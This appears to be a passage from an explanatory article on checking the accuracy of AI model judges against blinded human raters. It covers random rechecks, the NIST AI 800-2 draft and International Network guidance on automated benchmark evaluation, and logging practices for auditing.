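The judge's true accuracy is 85% in all three columns. Even a perfect second rater makes the judge look more accurate than it is, because the only human mistakes left in the record are ones the judge also makes. With a deferential second rater, the record is hardly more accurate than before but agrees with the judge on nearly everything.

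The evaluator can avoid most of this by adding to the recheck a random sample of the 166 answers on which the rater and the judge agreed. The second rater shouldn't know which answers are which or see any earlier score. Checking 40 of the 166 would turn up about two of the eight shared mistakes, enough to show that there are more. The log should also note which rechecks the judge prompted. Anyone who later wants to measure that judge's accuracy should use the original locked scores, or have people recheck a purely random sample.

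### Official guidance on automated grading

Two official documents cover automated evaluation, and both are advisory. NIST, the US standards agency, announced the first, a draft called NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft was open for comments until 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version as of early December. The second document, the International Network's guidance, builds on the NIST draft. The network's members are government bodies from the European Union and nine countries, including the US and the UK.

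NIST says automated benchmarks are useful when an organisation is short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that they can't meet every evaluation objective. Its draft covers setting objectives, running the tests and reporting the results. According to the Princeton researchers, the draft advises evaluators to consider publishing results for individual items alongside the totals, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Item results and transcripts would both help readers check individual scores, whether a person or a model gave them.

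The International Network says evaluators should decide explicitly whether to use automated grading, and ask whether it distorts what they are trying to measure. Evaluators who use a model judge should check it against human judgments on a representative sample. It also suggests using several judges, measuring their agreement and applying prediction-powered inference. It considers automated evaluation particularly valuable as "a baseline or screening tool alongside periodic human review".

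This guidance is compatible with building a human-scored record, but it doesn't specify how large the representative sample should be, how to blind raters or how to settle their disagreements. An evaluator could follow all of it and still check a model judge against people who had already seen the judge's scores.

The International Network recommends keeping the judge's full logs, along with the model version and settings. This is useful even when the judge's scores stay outside the record. If the evaluator stores the logs separately from the human scores, with the time of each request, an auditor can confirm that the raters had locked their scores before the judge's became available.
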